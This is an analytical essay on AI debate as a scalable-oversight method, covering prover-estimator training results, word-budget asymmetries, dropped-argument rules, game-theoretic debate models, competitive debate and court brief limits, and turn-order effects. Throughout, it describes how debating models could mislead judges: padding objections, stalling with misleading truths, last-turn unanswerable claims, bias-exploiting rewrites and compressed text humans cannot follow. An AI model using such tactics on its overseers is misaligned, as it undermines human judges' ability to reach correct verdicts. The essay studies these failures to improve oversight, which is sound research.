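In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) say they made the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator were separate copies of the same small Llama model, mainly one with a billion parameters. They debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, taken from a reading-comprehension collection that several earlier debate studies had used. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave them probabilities, and the prover chose which subclaim to pursue. At the end, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claim several times and ruled by majority vote.

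Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each. After every iteration, the researchers adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score,

(*y* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the estimated probability, and *y* is 1 if the stronger model considered the claim true and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, by reinforcement learning. It was supposed to learn to find claims on which the estimator was wrong, and to split claims in ways that led to correct answers.

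Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. In a published transcript from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims strayed from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%, even though it was given the passage. An eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations and did no better.

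Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and learning. The theory describes how two players behave once each is responding well to the other, but gradual training may never reach that point. They think several weaknesses reinforced one another. Badly split claims are hard to judge, which makes the verdicts noisy. An estimator trained on noisy verdicts doesn't become accurate, and because its errors are random, the prover has nothing systematic to exploit.

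That is a plausible account of these runs, but the runs can't show that the failure is structural and would persist with better models. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. The models were also too weak to split a claim sensibly to begin with, and the researchers list model size among the limitations. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got two-player training to work with much stronger models, though their game was simpler, with one critique and no tree. Guan and Hou planned to compare their system with a single model and with ordinary debate, but they do not report how often any of the three answered the questions correctly.

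The runs provide even less evidence about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou limited the depth of the trees and the number of sub-claims to save tokens and time, which left little room to hide a flaw, and they did not measure whether any debater tried to. Irving has complained more broadly that scalable oversight experiments since the original debate paper have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets built to probe it. Guan and Hou want to get the estimator to give accurate probabilities on well-formed claims before testing the protocol on deep trees with hidden flaws.

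## Why debaters leave points unanswered

A debater may know what is wrong with an objection but have no room to explain it. Suppose Alice claims that her binary search program works on every sorted list, and Bob has 150 words to attack it. He raises five objections of 30 words each: the program fails on an empty list, it returns the wrong item if the list has duplicates, it fails on unsorted lists, it can loop forever, and it adds two positions whose sum can overflow. Alice also has 150 words, but each answer takes 60 because she has to cite the relevant lines and trace what they do. She can answer two objections in full, but her remaining 30 words are too few for a third answer, so three objections go unanswered.

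In general, if an objection costs *a* words, an answer costs *b*, and each side has *W* words, Bob can raise *W*/*a* objections and Alice can answer at most *W*/*b* of them. When *b* is greater than *a*, the share she can answer is at most

(*W*/*b*) ÷ (*W*/*a*) = *a*/*b*.

In the example, Alice can answer at most half of Bob's objections. The limit *W* cancels out, so giving both sides more words doesn't help. With 300 words each, Bob can raise ten objections and Alice can answer five. Extra rounds don't help either if Bob keeps adding objections. Over three rounds of 150 words, he can raise 15 and she can answer six. To answer them all, Alice would need twice Bob's allowance, or the rules would have to limit him to two objections per turn. She can exceed this bound only if one answer deals with several objections at once, for example because they share a mistaken premise.

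The gap also affects how Alice uses her 150 words. If both sides may attack and the judge counts unanswered points, she can either answer two of Bob's objections or raise five of her own. Raising five helps her more, and Bob faces the same choice, so both may end up attacking without answering each other.

Brandolini's law, a popular saying, holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of misleading techniques in news writing, cites it to explain why people who make unfounded claims like to leave the disproof to others. At that ratio, Alice could answer at most a tenth of what Bob raises. But the ratio isn't a measurement, and the gap doesn't always favour the dishonest side. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while confirming it means looking at a great many swans. *The Cost of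 Information* (2018) builds this asymmetry into an economic model. If a test gives a telling result with a small probability ε, a test that can confirm the universal claim may cost about log(1/ε) times as much as one that can refute it, or roughly seven times as much when ε is 0.001. The model assumes the asymmetry rather than proving it, but it fits the binary search. An easy objection tells the judge what they need to know if the program has the bug, but if the program is correct, objections that are just as easy to make can use up all of Alice's space.

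### What an unanswered point can mean

Suppose Alice answers the objections about empty lists and duplicates but not the other three. She may have reached the word limit. If her program finds the middle position safely, she has good answers to the objections about overflow and endless loops, but the judge never sees them.

If her program has Bentley's bug, she has no good answer on overflow. She could partly answer the point about endless loops, but her answer would depend on the middle position always lying between the lowest and the highest, and that would draw attention to the sum that overflows. So she may leave the point about loops unanswered to protect herself on overflow. Her claim was never about unsorted lists, and she may trust the judge to notice that.

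The judge reads the same 120 words in all these cases, and debaters' instructions often make the cases harder to tell apart. Carro and colleagues told each debater to counter the opponent's criticisms but never to concede or abandon its assigned statement. A debater who can't admit that a point is lost has to either argue against it anyway or leave it out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of debates over factual claims, the debater is told to list the opponent's critiques in its thinking before the third round. A judge who could see this list would at least know which points the debater had noticed.

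Alice could also use her last 30 words to label each unanswered point with a reason, such as "Unsorted lists: outside my claim" or "Overflow: answer available, no space." She would be tempted to use false labels, so this only works if the judge can ask for the missing answer or penalise her for not having one.

The weight a judge should give Alice's silence on an objection depends mostly on how much room she had to answer. Suppose the judge thinks an objection has a 20% chance of being sound, and Alice never answers sound objections. If lack of space makes her leave 60% of unsound objections unanswered, her silence should raise the judge's estimate to only 29%. If she has room to answer everything and overlooks only 5% of unsound objections, her silence should raise it to 83%.

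### Concession, nothing, or a reason to check

Some designers treat an unanswered point as a concession, a convention borrowed from competitive debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a study of overconfidence in which ten models debated policy questions, used this rule in its instructions to debaters: "Dropped arguments are considered conceded." But its AI judges had to assess a dropped argument as if it had not been dropped, and only then consider whether the lack of a reply weakened the other side's case. So the debaters were given a harsher rule than the judges. The study can't show which rule gives better verdicts, because the questions had no agreed answers and the judges were unreliable. All six votes agreed in only 38% of debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of all debates.

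If one conceded objection is enough to lose, Bob can win by raising more objections than Alice can answer, even if her program works. The debate then lacks completeness, since a true claim can lose. The rule also comes close to the fallacy of treating a statement as true because nobody has disproved it. A lack of evidence can still mean something, and *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites experiments by Oaksford and Hahn in which it swayed people, especially after many attempts to find evidence. But a debater who stops at 150 words has not made many attempts.

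If the judge reads nothing into silence, Bob loses his reason to pad his list. However, Alice can then skip the overflow objection without penalty, and the judge has to assess any objection she skips as Bob wrote it. The judge can do this when Bob supplies the two numbers, because anyone can add them up, but may get it wrong when a mistaken objection sounds convincing and only someone who knows the program well could explain the error.

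The remaining option is to treat an unanswered point as something to check. Checking takes the judge's time, so the judge should start with objections that would disprove the whole claim, rather than ones about style, and with those Alice could have answered briefly. In the example, every answer takes 60 words, but real answers vary in length. If the program is correct, Alice might need only 20 words to answer the overflow point: *The program adds half the gap between the two positions to the lower, so the sum never exceeds the higher.* She had 30 words left, so she had room for this answer. Lack of space is a much better excuse for leaving out a longer one, such as a proof that the loop always ends.

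Judges don't always check arguments when they should. In the two model pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the rate at which the judge verified arguments fell by tens of percentage points when a critic took part.

People can be distracted too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong, and only 30% of participants correctly identified the rewritten side. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so verdicts may shift less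 in ordinary debates.

Among those who explained their verdicts, people who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the responses to counterarguments before they choose a winner. They haven't tested this, and the people who looked at physical evidence may just have been better judges. Such a checklist would also need a rule for missing responses, or judges might mark one as a failure even when there was no room to respond.

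### Two reports out of five

A judge can learn more from what a debater leaves out when it is clear what the debater could have said instead. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) works out the best rules for a very short debate. In an example they gave to students, which fits their model, Alice says that one TV channel is better and Bob prefers another. An expert has written a report on each of the five weekdays, saying which channel was better that day, and the right verdict is the channel that won at least three days. Both debaters know all five reports, but they can cite only those in their own favour and can't misquote them. The listener has time for only two reports.

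The five reports can come out in 32 ways. If only Alice speaks, and wins by citing any two favourable days, the verdict is wrong in the ten cases where exactly two days favour her. It helps to be fussier about which two. If both must come from Monday to Wednesday, or else be Thursday and Friday, only four verdicts are wrong. If Alice and Bob each cite one report at the same time, the best rule still makes five mistakes on average. But if Alice goes first and Bob replies, the minimum is three. One rule that achieves this is:

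| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose Monday, Tuesday and Thursday favour Alice, and she cites Monday. Bob needs to cite Tuesday to win, but it doesn't favour him, so he cites Wednesday and the listener rules for Alice. Each has cited one day, but Bob would have cited Tuesday if he could, so the listener can infer that Tuesday favours Alice too. She then has a majority in three of the four ways the remaining two days could turn out. If Bob had replied with Tuesday, Alice would have had a majority in only one of the five cases consistent with how both of them play.

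This rule treats equally good evidence unequally. Alice wins if she cites Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday, but she also wins if she cites Wednesday and he replies with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has some pair of reports like this, where neither is an adequate reply to the other. The same evidence can be worthless as a reply to one argument and decisive as a reply to another.

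People seem to expect something similar. When Tuesday's report was unfavourable to a debater, 69% of 58 students at Tel Aviv University thought Wednesday's report would make a better reply than Thursday's. In another question, an opponent cites falling educational standards in Bangkok, and the debater has time to mention only one city where standards have risen. Half of 38 students picked Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein's later paper, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, adds a question about a band. Someone praises the musician on the far left, and 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician next to him than one farther along. These surveys show which replies people find persuasive, but they don't show that people who judge this way reach more accurate verdicts.

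The best rule would also be hard to put into practice. No judge would think of the table above, and a rule simple enough to state in ordinary language may do much worse. Suppose two of the five cities are in the Far East, and the rule can mention only whether a city is in the Far East. The best debate with a reply then leads to seven mistakes out of 32, while a single speaker who must cite two cities from the same group still leads to only four. So in this model, expecting a debater to answer a point with one of the same kind is worse than hearing two points from one side.

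Every argument in the model is also the same length. In the binary-search debate, if Bob raises overflow and Alice talks about duplicates instead, a judge might infer that she has no answer on overflow. That inference is weaker if the overflow answer would have taken 60 words and the one about duplicates took 20.

### Confusing the judge and using up turns

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate in which each debater reveals one true fact per round. The judge knows in advance how likely each fact was and updates correctly on the ones revealed, but doesn't take into account that the debaters chose them. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, an honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets it right, but just one more fact can make the verdict as wrong as possible.

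The trouble is easiest to see when one side has much more to prove. Suppose a program works only if all ten of its parts work, each part has a 50% chance of working, and the debate has three rounds. All ten parts do work, and Alice demonstrates three of them. Bob has no faulty part to reveal, so he mentions three irrelevant facts. With seven parts still unverified, the judge gives the program a 1 in 128 chance of working. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener would conclude that the program probably works, because Bob knew about every part and could have won by revealing a faulty one. In this example, the short debate fails only because the judge ignores Bob's failure to reveal a faulty part.

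A debate can also make the judge change sides repeatedly, with confidence each time. Suppose a ten-step derivation contains four sign errors that cancel out, so the result is right. If the judge expects errors in only 1% of steps, hearing about one error makes the judge about 92% sure that the result is wrong. A second error makes the judge about 93% sure that it is right, and a third reverses the verdict again. If the debate stops there, the judge rejects a correct result without knowing that there is a fourth error.

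A debater can also stall by making true but misleading points that the opponent must use turns to explain. Suppose Bob points out that the program opens a file and never closes it. That looks like a bug until Alice explains that the language closes the file automatically. Her explanation returns the judge to their earlier view, but leaves her one turn fewer for her own case. If the explanation takes *k* turns, Bob can use up *k* of Alice's turns with one of his own. Suppose Alice has eight turns and needs five to prove her claim, and each distraction takes two turns to explain. She can answer one distraction, for a total of seven turns, but answering two would require nine.

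This is the word-budget problem again, with *a* = 1 and *b* = *k*, except that all of Bob's points are true, so checking facts and punishing lies wouldn't stop him. Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether someone is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. The separate debate would also need its own words and turns.

In some debates, leaving facts out does little harm. If each fact is independent evidence, the facts' effects on the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true) add up. Each debater then does best to use their strongest facts. If they present them from strongest to weakest, no fact they leave out is stronger than the last one they gave.

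Suppose 20 facts bear on a question, and the debaters reveal six of them in three rounds. If each side's last fact moved the log-odds by 0.1, the other 14 can move it by at most 1.4. A judge who finishes at a log-odds of 2, or 88%, then knows that all 20 facts would put the probability between 65% and 97%. The full evidence would not change the verdict, even though most of it never came up. The same reasoning would be a serious mistake with a proof, where one missing step can matter more than everything the debaters said.

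### One decisive point

If one flaw is enough to refute a claim, Bob doesn't need five objections. Glazer and Rubinstein show how much this can help by changing one of their own rules. Alice now names three days that she says favour her, without showing any reports, and Bob wins only if he can produce a report proving that one of those days favours him. This debate never gives a wrong verdict, and the listener reads at most one report because Alice doesn't have to prove her statements and Bob has to disprove only one.

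Telling a debater to make only the decisive point, as Kenton and colleagues told their critic in 2026, applies the same idea to ordinary arguments. Bob can use all 150 words for one objection, including the numbers or quotations needed to check it. Alice then has ample room for a 60-word answer, so her silence would be much better evidence that she doesn't have one.

A single objection is also easier to test. In a debate published by Kenton and colleagues, the problem was to find every *x* for which log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The proposer correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed that the proposer had made a "single, outcome-changing error" in ruling out *x* = 1. The judge put 1 into the three expressions, got 0, 1 and 2/3, saw that these don't form a geometric sequence, and rejected the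 objection.

But the critic may not pick the strongest objection. In that debate, the answer 1/4 gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, which many textbooks wouldn't accept as geometric because its ratio is zero. The answer key did accept it, so the critic would still have been wrong, but that objection was more serious than the one it made.

How many points a critic should name depends on how well he can rank them. Suppose Bob has five objections, only one of them is sound, and the judge has time to check two. If Bob lists all five and the judge picks two at random, the judge finds the sound one 40% of the time. If Bob names only the objection he thinks is strongest, and it is the sound one 60% of the time, the judge finds it 60% of the time. If his choice is right only 30% of the time, it is better to list all five than to name one. Naming two would do at least as well as naming one, since the judge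 can check both and Alice can answer both in 120 words.

Full coverage makes more sense when no single objection is decisive. To refute a claim that rests on many measurements, a critic has to show that many of them are wrong or that they share a fault. Policy questions are often similar. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* models debates over several issues, and in that model arguments against an option affect the outcome more than arguments for it. In such cases, a critic limited to one point may leave out something the judge needs to weigh. The prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* accordingly offers points for exposing flaws, countering critiques and answering the judge's questions. But it also sets a word limit, so a debater who tries to do all three may not explain any argument properly.

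When Bob names only one flaw in Alice's argument, he is not conceding that the rest is correct. If that objection fails, the judge can infer that Bob's others were probably weaker, provided Bob is good at telling which of his objections is strongest. The inference is less reliable if he chose the objection he thought the judge was most likely to believe, which he has a strong incentive to do if he is rewarded for winning the judge's vote.

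## Time and page limits in competitive debate and in courts

Debaters and lawyers worked under hard limits long before AI researchers did, and they have had decades to learn how to win within them. American policy debate is probably the most extreme case. Two teams of two students argue over whether the US government should adopt a certain kind of policy. The affirmative team presents a plan and the negative team attacks it. The teams set out their arguments in constructive speeches, and in rebuttals they may only develop and answer arguments already made.

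The National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026) set the speech times for a college championship, and the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) sets shorter ones for high schools. Both use the same speech order.

| Speech | College | High school |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| First negative constructive | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
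| Second affirmative constructive | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Second negative constructive | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| First negative rebuttal | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Second negative rebuttal | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

After each constructive speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. Each college team also has ten minutes of preparation time, and any further preparation comes out of its speaking time. The debate takes about an hour and a half. If a judge in the early rounds has not handed in a decision 2 hours and 45 minutes after the official start, a coin toss replaces that judge's vote.

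In college debate, each team speaks for 30 minutes, but the negative team has two speeches in a row, with only a cross-examination between them. The affirmative then has six minutes to answer 15 minutes of argument. In return, it gets the last speech.

The ban on new arguments in rebuttals keeps a team from saving its best point until the opponents can no longer reply. It is mostly a convention that judges enforce. The National Speech & Debate Association's rules for policy debate set the order and length of the speeches but do not include the ban. Judges usually let the first affirmative rebuttal include new answers to arguments from the negative's last constructive speech, since the affirmative had no earlier chance to respond.

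Another convention is that a dropped argument counts as conceded. If the negative says that the plan will cost $10 billion and the affirmative never replies, the judge is supposed to accept the figure, even if it sounds too high. This makes sense in a contest of skill, because a judge who supplied the missing answer would be doing one team's work for it.

### Why policy debaters speak so fast

Two conventions in competitive debate reward teams for making many arguments. A team can't bring up in a rebuttal what it left out of its constructive speeches, so it mentions every argument it might want later. And any argument the opponents don't get to is treated as true in the debate. Some arguments can also win a debate alone. At the National Debate Tournament, topicality is a "voting issue", so a judge can decide the whole debate on the objection that the plan falls outside the set topic. The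 negative can raise this objection in under a minute, and the affirmative could lose the debate by ignoring it.

Since the limit is in minutes, debaters can also fit in more arguments by talking faster. A former high-school debater writes in *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that many debaters speak at about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the pace of an ordinary speech. At that pace, a nine-minute constructive speech can hold about 2,700 words instead of 1,350.

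If Alice and Bob both talk faster, Alice can't answer a larger share of Bob's objections, just as she couldn't if both had a higher word limit. But if only Bob doubles his speed, he can raise twice as many objections, and Alice can answer only half as large a share of them. Each side therefore does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Once both have doubled their speed, neither has gained an advantage, and the judge has twice as much to follow.

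Time pressure is greatest in the first affirmative rebuttal. Suppose the negative has made 30 points in its 15 minutes. The affirmative speaker has six minutes to reply, or 12 seconds per point, which is enough for 30 words at an ordinary pace or 60 at 300 words a minute. So the speaker answers points together when they share a premise and deliberately concedes some minor ones.

The negative can then see which of its arguments got the weakest answer and spend its last speech on that one, so a debate that began with six objections may end with one. Theoretical debate protocols narrow the dispute in a similar way, but there Bob picks the claim he believes is false, whereas a negative team picks based on how badly the affirmative answered. The team may therefore abandon the best objection to the plan.

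Debaters also save time by reading aloud only part of each quotation. The National Speech & Debate Association allows this as long as the skipped words remain in the written text, where the opponents and the judge can read them. A debater who replaces words in the middle of a quotation with an ellipsis loses the debate. A debater who changes the author's conclusion by deleting a word such as "not" is also disqualified. These rules reduce some of the harm done by shortening evidence, and they take up no speaking time.

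### What former debaters conclude

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a former debater, treats fast speech as an accepted way of gaming the rules. It still argues that AI researchers should try the structure of competitive debate, because it has been refined over decades. Two other former debaters who replied to the post are more sceptical.

David Africa, who won a major tournament in parliamentary debate, thinks human debate formats teach more about how AI debate can fail than about what it could achieve. Debaters pick up phrases such as "structural reasons" and use them incorrectly, or speak very quickly, because judges reward these habits. Africa has seen something similar in a few AI debate experiments. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, which used bold type and called flaws "catastrophic", fit this description well.

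Ethan Elasky says that policy debate and the one-on-one Lincoln-Douglas format have "degenerated" because they have faced the most pressure to optimise. Little remains fixed except the two sides, the speech times and the topic, which debaters often don't discuss. Elasky also points out that debaters need a reward for conceding. In policy debate, conceding a minor point frees time for a better one. In a protocol with only a proposal, one critique and a verdict, a debater gains nothing by conceding.

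Africa adds that extra roles and rules make the two sides less alike, which could weaken the benefits of self-play and make the protocol harder to analyse.

All of this is testimony from experienced people, and the post's author says it offers no empirical findings. Policy debate is good evidence of what clever competitors do under a time limit. But it can't show whether the limit makes verdicts more or less accurate, because there is no known correct answer to whether the government should adopt a policy, and the same students argue both sides in different rounds.

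### The cap on appeal briefs

In a US federal appeal, the side that lost in the trial court (the appellant) argues in a written brief that the court made a mistake. The side that won (the appellee) answers in its own brief, and the appellant may file a reply. Usually three judges decide the case. From 1979, the rules limited main briefs to 50 pages. In 1998, when lawyers were writing on computers, a limit of 14,000 words replaced the page limit. Since December 2016, Rule 32 of the appellate rules has limited main briefs to 13,000 words and replies to half that. The limit for a main brief is about 29 times the 450 words that Khan and colleagues gave each debater.

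The Second Circuit's marked-up *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2016) shows that headings, footnotes and quotations count towards the limit, but tables of contents and citations do not. Lawyers must certify the length but may rely on their word processor's count.

The cut began in 2014, when the rules committee proposed a limit of 12,500 words. It believed that its predecessors had converted 50 pages into words at 280 a page, when 250 was more accurate. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had served on the committee in 1998, recalled that they had instead counted the words in Supreme Court briefs and drawn on an earlier rule of his own court. The American Bar Association's Council of Appellate Lawyers also denied that there had been a mistake. The committee settled on 260 words a page, which gives 13,000. In its official note, it also mentioned "concern about the length of briefs" and said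 it expected courts to allow longer ones in complex cases.

The Valley News' *A Move to Make Legal Briefs Briefer* (2016) cites an estimate that a federal appeals judge might have to read 42 million words a year. At 250 words a minute, that would take 2,800 hours, which is more than a full-time job. "You get numb," said Judge Laurence Silberman. Judge Mary Beck Briscoe wanted lawyers to leave out secondary arguments that they would probably lose.

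Most lawyers who commented on the proposal to shorten federal appellate briefs opposed it. The law professor Will Baude, who read most of the comments, suggests a reason in *The proposed change to the length of federal appellate briefs*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. Lawyers have to decide what to leave out before they know what the judges will think, whereas a judge who has finished a case knows which arguments were a waste of time. Suppose a lawyer has room for five of six plausible arguments, only one of which would win. If the lawyer can't tell which one that is, there is a one in six chance of cutting it. Baude also considers a more cynical explanation, that lawyers bill by the hour and judges don't, but doubts it.

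Appeals courts generally treat an argument missing from the appellant's opening brief as forfeited. Raising it in the reply brief is usually too late, though judges can make exceptions. Like policy debaters, lawyers therefore have a reason to include weak arguments just in case, even though the length limit pushes them to drop those arguments.

But forfeiture penalises a side for not raising its own point, whereas the dropped-argument convention penalises it for not answering its opponent's. If an appellee doesn't answer an argument, the judges can still look up the law and reject the argument themselves, while a policy debate judge is supposed to accept it.

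The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2016) reported that the Second, Seventh, Ninth and Federal Circuits, which include some of the busiest appeals courts in the country, had indicated they would keep the 14,000-word limit for briefs. Rule 32 allows this because it lets a court accept briefs longer than the national limit, though a court can't require shorter ones. The national limit seems unlikely to change soon, since the changes to Rule 32 discussed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) concern printing and briefs from outside parties.

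### Do longer briefs win?

Many judges say that short briefs are more persuasive. Sisk and Heise (2015), in *Too Many Notes*, tested this on a random sample of civil appeals in which both sides had lawyers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided these appeals from 2010 to 2013. Sisk and Heise recorded 816 votes by individual judges and counted a vote as a win for the appellant if the judge voted to overturn any part of the trial court's decision. Appellants won 34.4% of the votes.

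In Sisk and Heise's study, appellants' briefs averaged 10,355 words when the appellants won and 8,776 when they lost. Appellants with briefs of up to 3,000 words always lost. Those with 10,001 to 11,000 words won nearly 55% of the time, and those with 12,001 to 14,000 won about 45%. The relationship between length and success held when Sisk and Heise controlled for the type of case, the kind of parties, the lawyers' experience, the stage at which the trial court had decided the case, and whether the judges heard oral argument. The length of the appellee's brief made no significant difference.

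Sisk and Heise call it "absurd" to conclude that length itself wins appeals. They suggest that complicated cases offer more chances to find a reversible error and take more words to explain. A lawyer with a hopeless appeal may have little to write. If so, padding a weak brief would achieve nothing, but a lower length limit could still hurt appellants whose good arguments take many words to explain.

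The 816 votes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most appeals contributed three votes, from judges who had read the same brief and probably agreed more often than not. The statistical tests accounted for the same judge voting in many cases, but not for several judges voting on the same case. The researchers also couldn't observe what a word limit removes. The average brief was thousands of words under the limit, and nobody knows what the longest briefs would have included with more room.

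Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, extended the work to three circuits and added measures of each case's complexity. They again found no evidence that shorter briefs persuade better, and called the evidence in favor of longer appellants' briefs "provocative". However, complex trial court proceedings seemed to be associated with votes to uphold the decision. This is some evidence against the idea that complexity explains both long briefs and reversals, although a trial court's decision can be vulnerable in ways these measures miss. The researchers also warn that some results depend on how they grouped the votes in the statistical tests.

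Earlier work they cite found that appellants who raised more issues tended to lose. So the successful long briefs may have been long because they explained a few points thoroughly, which is the opposite of what policy debaters do. But the earlier finding is also confounded, because a lawyer without one strong issue has more reason to list several weak ones.

Length mattered for appellants but not for appellees. The attacker needed less space than the defender in the binary-search debate but needs more in an appeal, because the judges start out inclined to trust the trial court. Which side a cap hurts therefore probably depends more on who has the burden of proof than on who is attacking.

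### What carries over to model debaters

Hard length limits carry over easily from courts and competitive debate to debate between models, and software can enforce them more strictly than a lawyer's signed word count can. Strategic omission carries over too, since a critic rewarded for winning will leave out whatever is least likely to sway the judge. Rules against late points are also worth having, because a model gains as much as a person does from making a point too late for anyone to answer.

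Preparation time is roughly equivalent to the hidden reasoning that models do before they write. A tournament gives both teams the same ten minutes to prepare, and a designer could likewise give both debaters the same number of reasoning tokens.

Speaking faster doesn't help in a written debate with a word limit, but models could compress their language instead. Bob's objection to the binary search might become *lo+hi>2³¹−1 → index<0*, which a word counter would count as about three words. Another model could probably follow it, but many people could not. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* asks whether models would start to write this way to save tokens, and whether anyone should encourage it. Surely no one should if the judge is a person.

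Fatigue also won't limit how many arguments a model prepares during a tournament. But human judges still get tired, and Silberman's complaint would apply just as well to someone reading AI debates all day.

Courts differ most from AI debate in what the judge can do when the limit is too tight. Appeals judges can allow a longer brief, question the lawyers in person, or order more briefing on a point that neither side covered. In the sample that Sisk and Heise studied, nearly 79% of the votes came from cases with oral argument. In most AI debate experiments, the judge has only the transcript. Being able to question the debaters didn't help the human judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates, but a judge who is missing one step of a proof has much more to gain from asking for it.

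## Turn order, late arguments and extra rounds

In policy debate, judges ignore new arguments in the rebuttals, but many debates between AI systems have no such rule. Suppose Alice proposes a correct binary search program, and Bob objects that adding two positions can overflow. Alice replies that her program never adds them, because it adds half the gap between them to the lower one. Bob then uses the fourth and last turn for a new objection. He claims that the search never ends on a list with one item, because the lower, middle and upper positions are all 0.

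This is false. After every failed comparison, the program moves the lower or the upper position past the middle, and it stops when the two cross. Alice could have explained this in about 25 words, but she has no turn left, so a higher word limit wouldn't help her. Bob has a last-mover advantage, the benefit of speaking when the opponent can no longer reply. A judge reading the transcript could easily mistake his objection for a dropped argument, although Alice never had the chance to answer it.

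Taking the last turn away from Bob would create a different problem. If the program did have the overflow bug, Alice might use her reply to falsely claim that it stores positions as 64-bit numbers, which would be large enough to avoid the bug. Bob would then need the fourth turn to quote the line that disproves this.

### How much the order matters

Kovařík and Carey prove that going second is never a disadvantage in their model, where skilled debaters take turns revealing facts. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the judge's final probability that Alice is right after she says *x* and Bob says *y*. Alice wants it to be high and Bob wants it to be low. Then

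max over *x* of [min over *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ min over *y* of [max over *x* of *p*(*x*, *y*)].

On the left, Alice speaks first and Bob picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right, Bob speaks first and Alice picks the reply that helps her most. Suppose Alice has room to defend only one of two parts of her program, and Bob has room to attack only one. The judge ends at 80% if she defended the part he attacked and at 30% if she didn't. If Alice goes first, Bob attacks the part she left undefended and the judge ends at 30%. If Bob goes first, she can defend the part he attacked, so the judge ends at 80%.

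Running a debate in both orders can therefore reveal an error in the judge's verdict. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 80% in the other, at least one verdict is 25 or more points away from what the judge would conclude after seeing all the facts. Agreement between the two orders is less informative, because both verdicts could be wrong in the same way. In the model, the gap between the two verdicts disappears once there are enough rounds to reveal every relevant fact.

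Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, in which four language models debated 145 questions of morality and opinion. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In some debates, both sides wrote each round at the same time. In others, the second debater read the first one's statement before replying, so it could attack three of its opponent's statements, while the first debater could attack only two. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, significantly favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models.

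With 290 verdicts per pairing, even a 60% win rate would be highly significant, so this is better evidence that the advantage exists than that it is large. Part of the advantage may come from the judge preferring whatever it reads last. The researchers could cancel out this preference in the simultaneous debates by swapping the two sides' statements, but not in the sequential ones, where each reply referred to the statement before it. Human judges may behave differently. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that the effect of the order of evidence depends on when the judge hears the question, and that many models differ from people in this respect. Because the questions in the debate experiment had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the second debater's advantage made verdicts less accurate.

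### A critic that agreed and then attacked

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to debate in the same four turns as Alice and Bob. The model played both proposer and critic, and learned by reinforcement learning from the verdicts of a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest levels of a standard collection of competition mathematics problems. The researchers also ran a two-turn version, with a proposal and a critique. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and another on the true answers.

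With the weak judge, both kinds of debate made the proposer more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on the true answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, all four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

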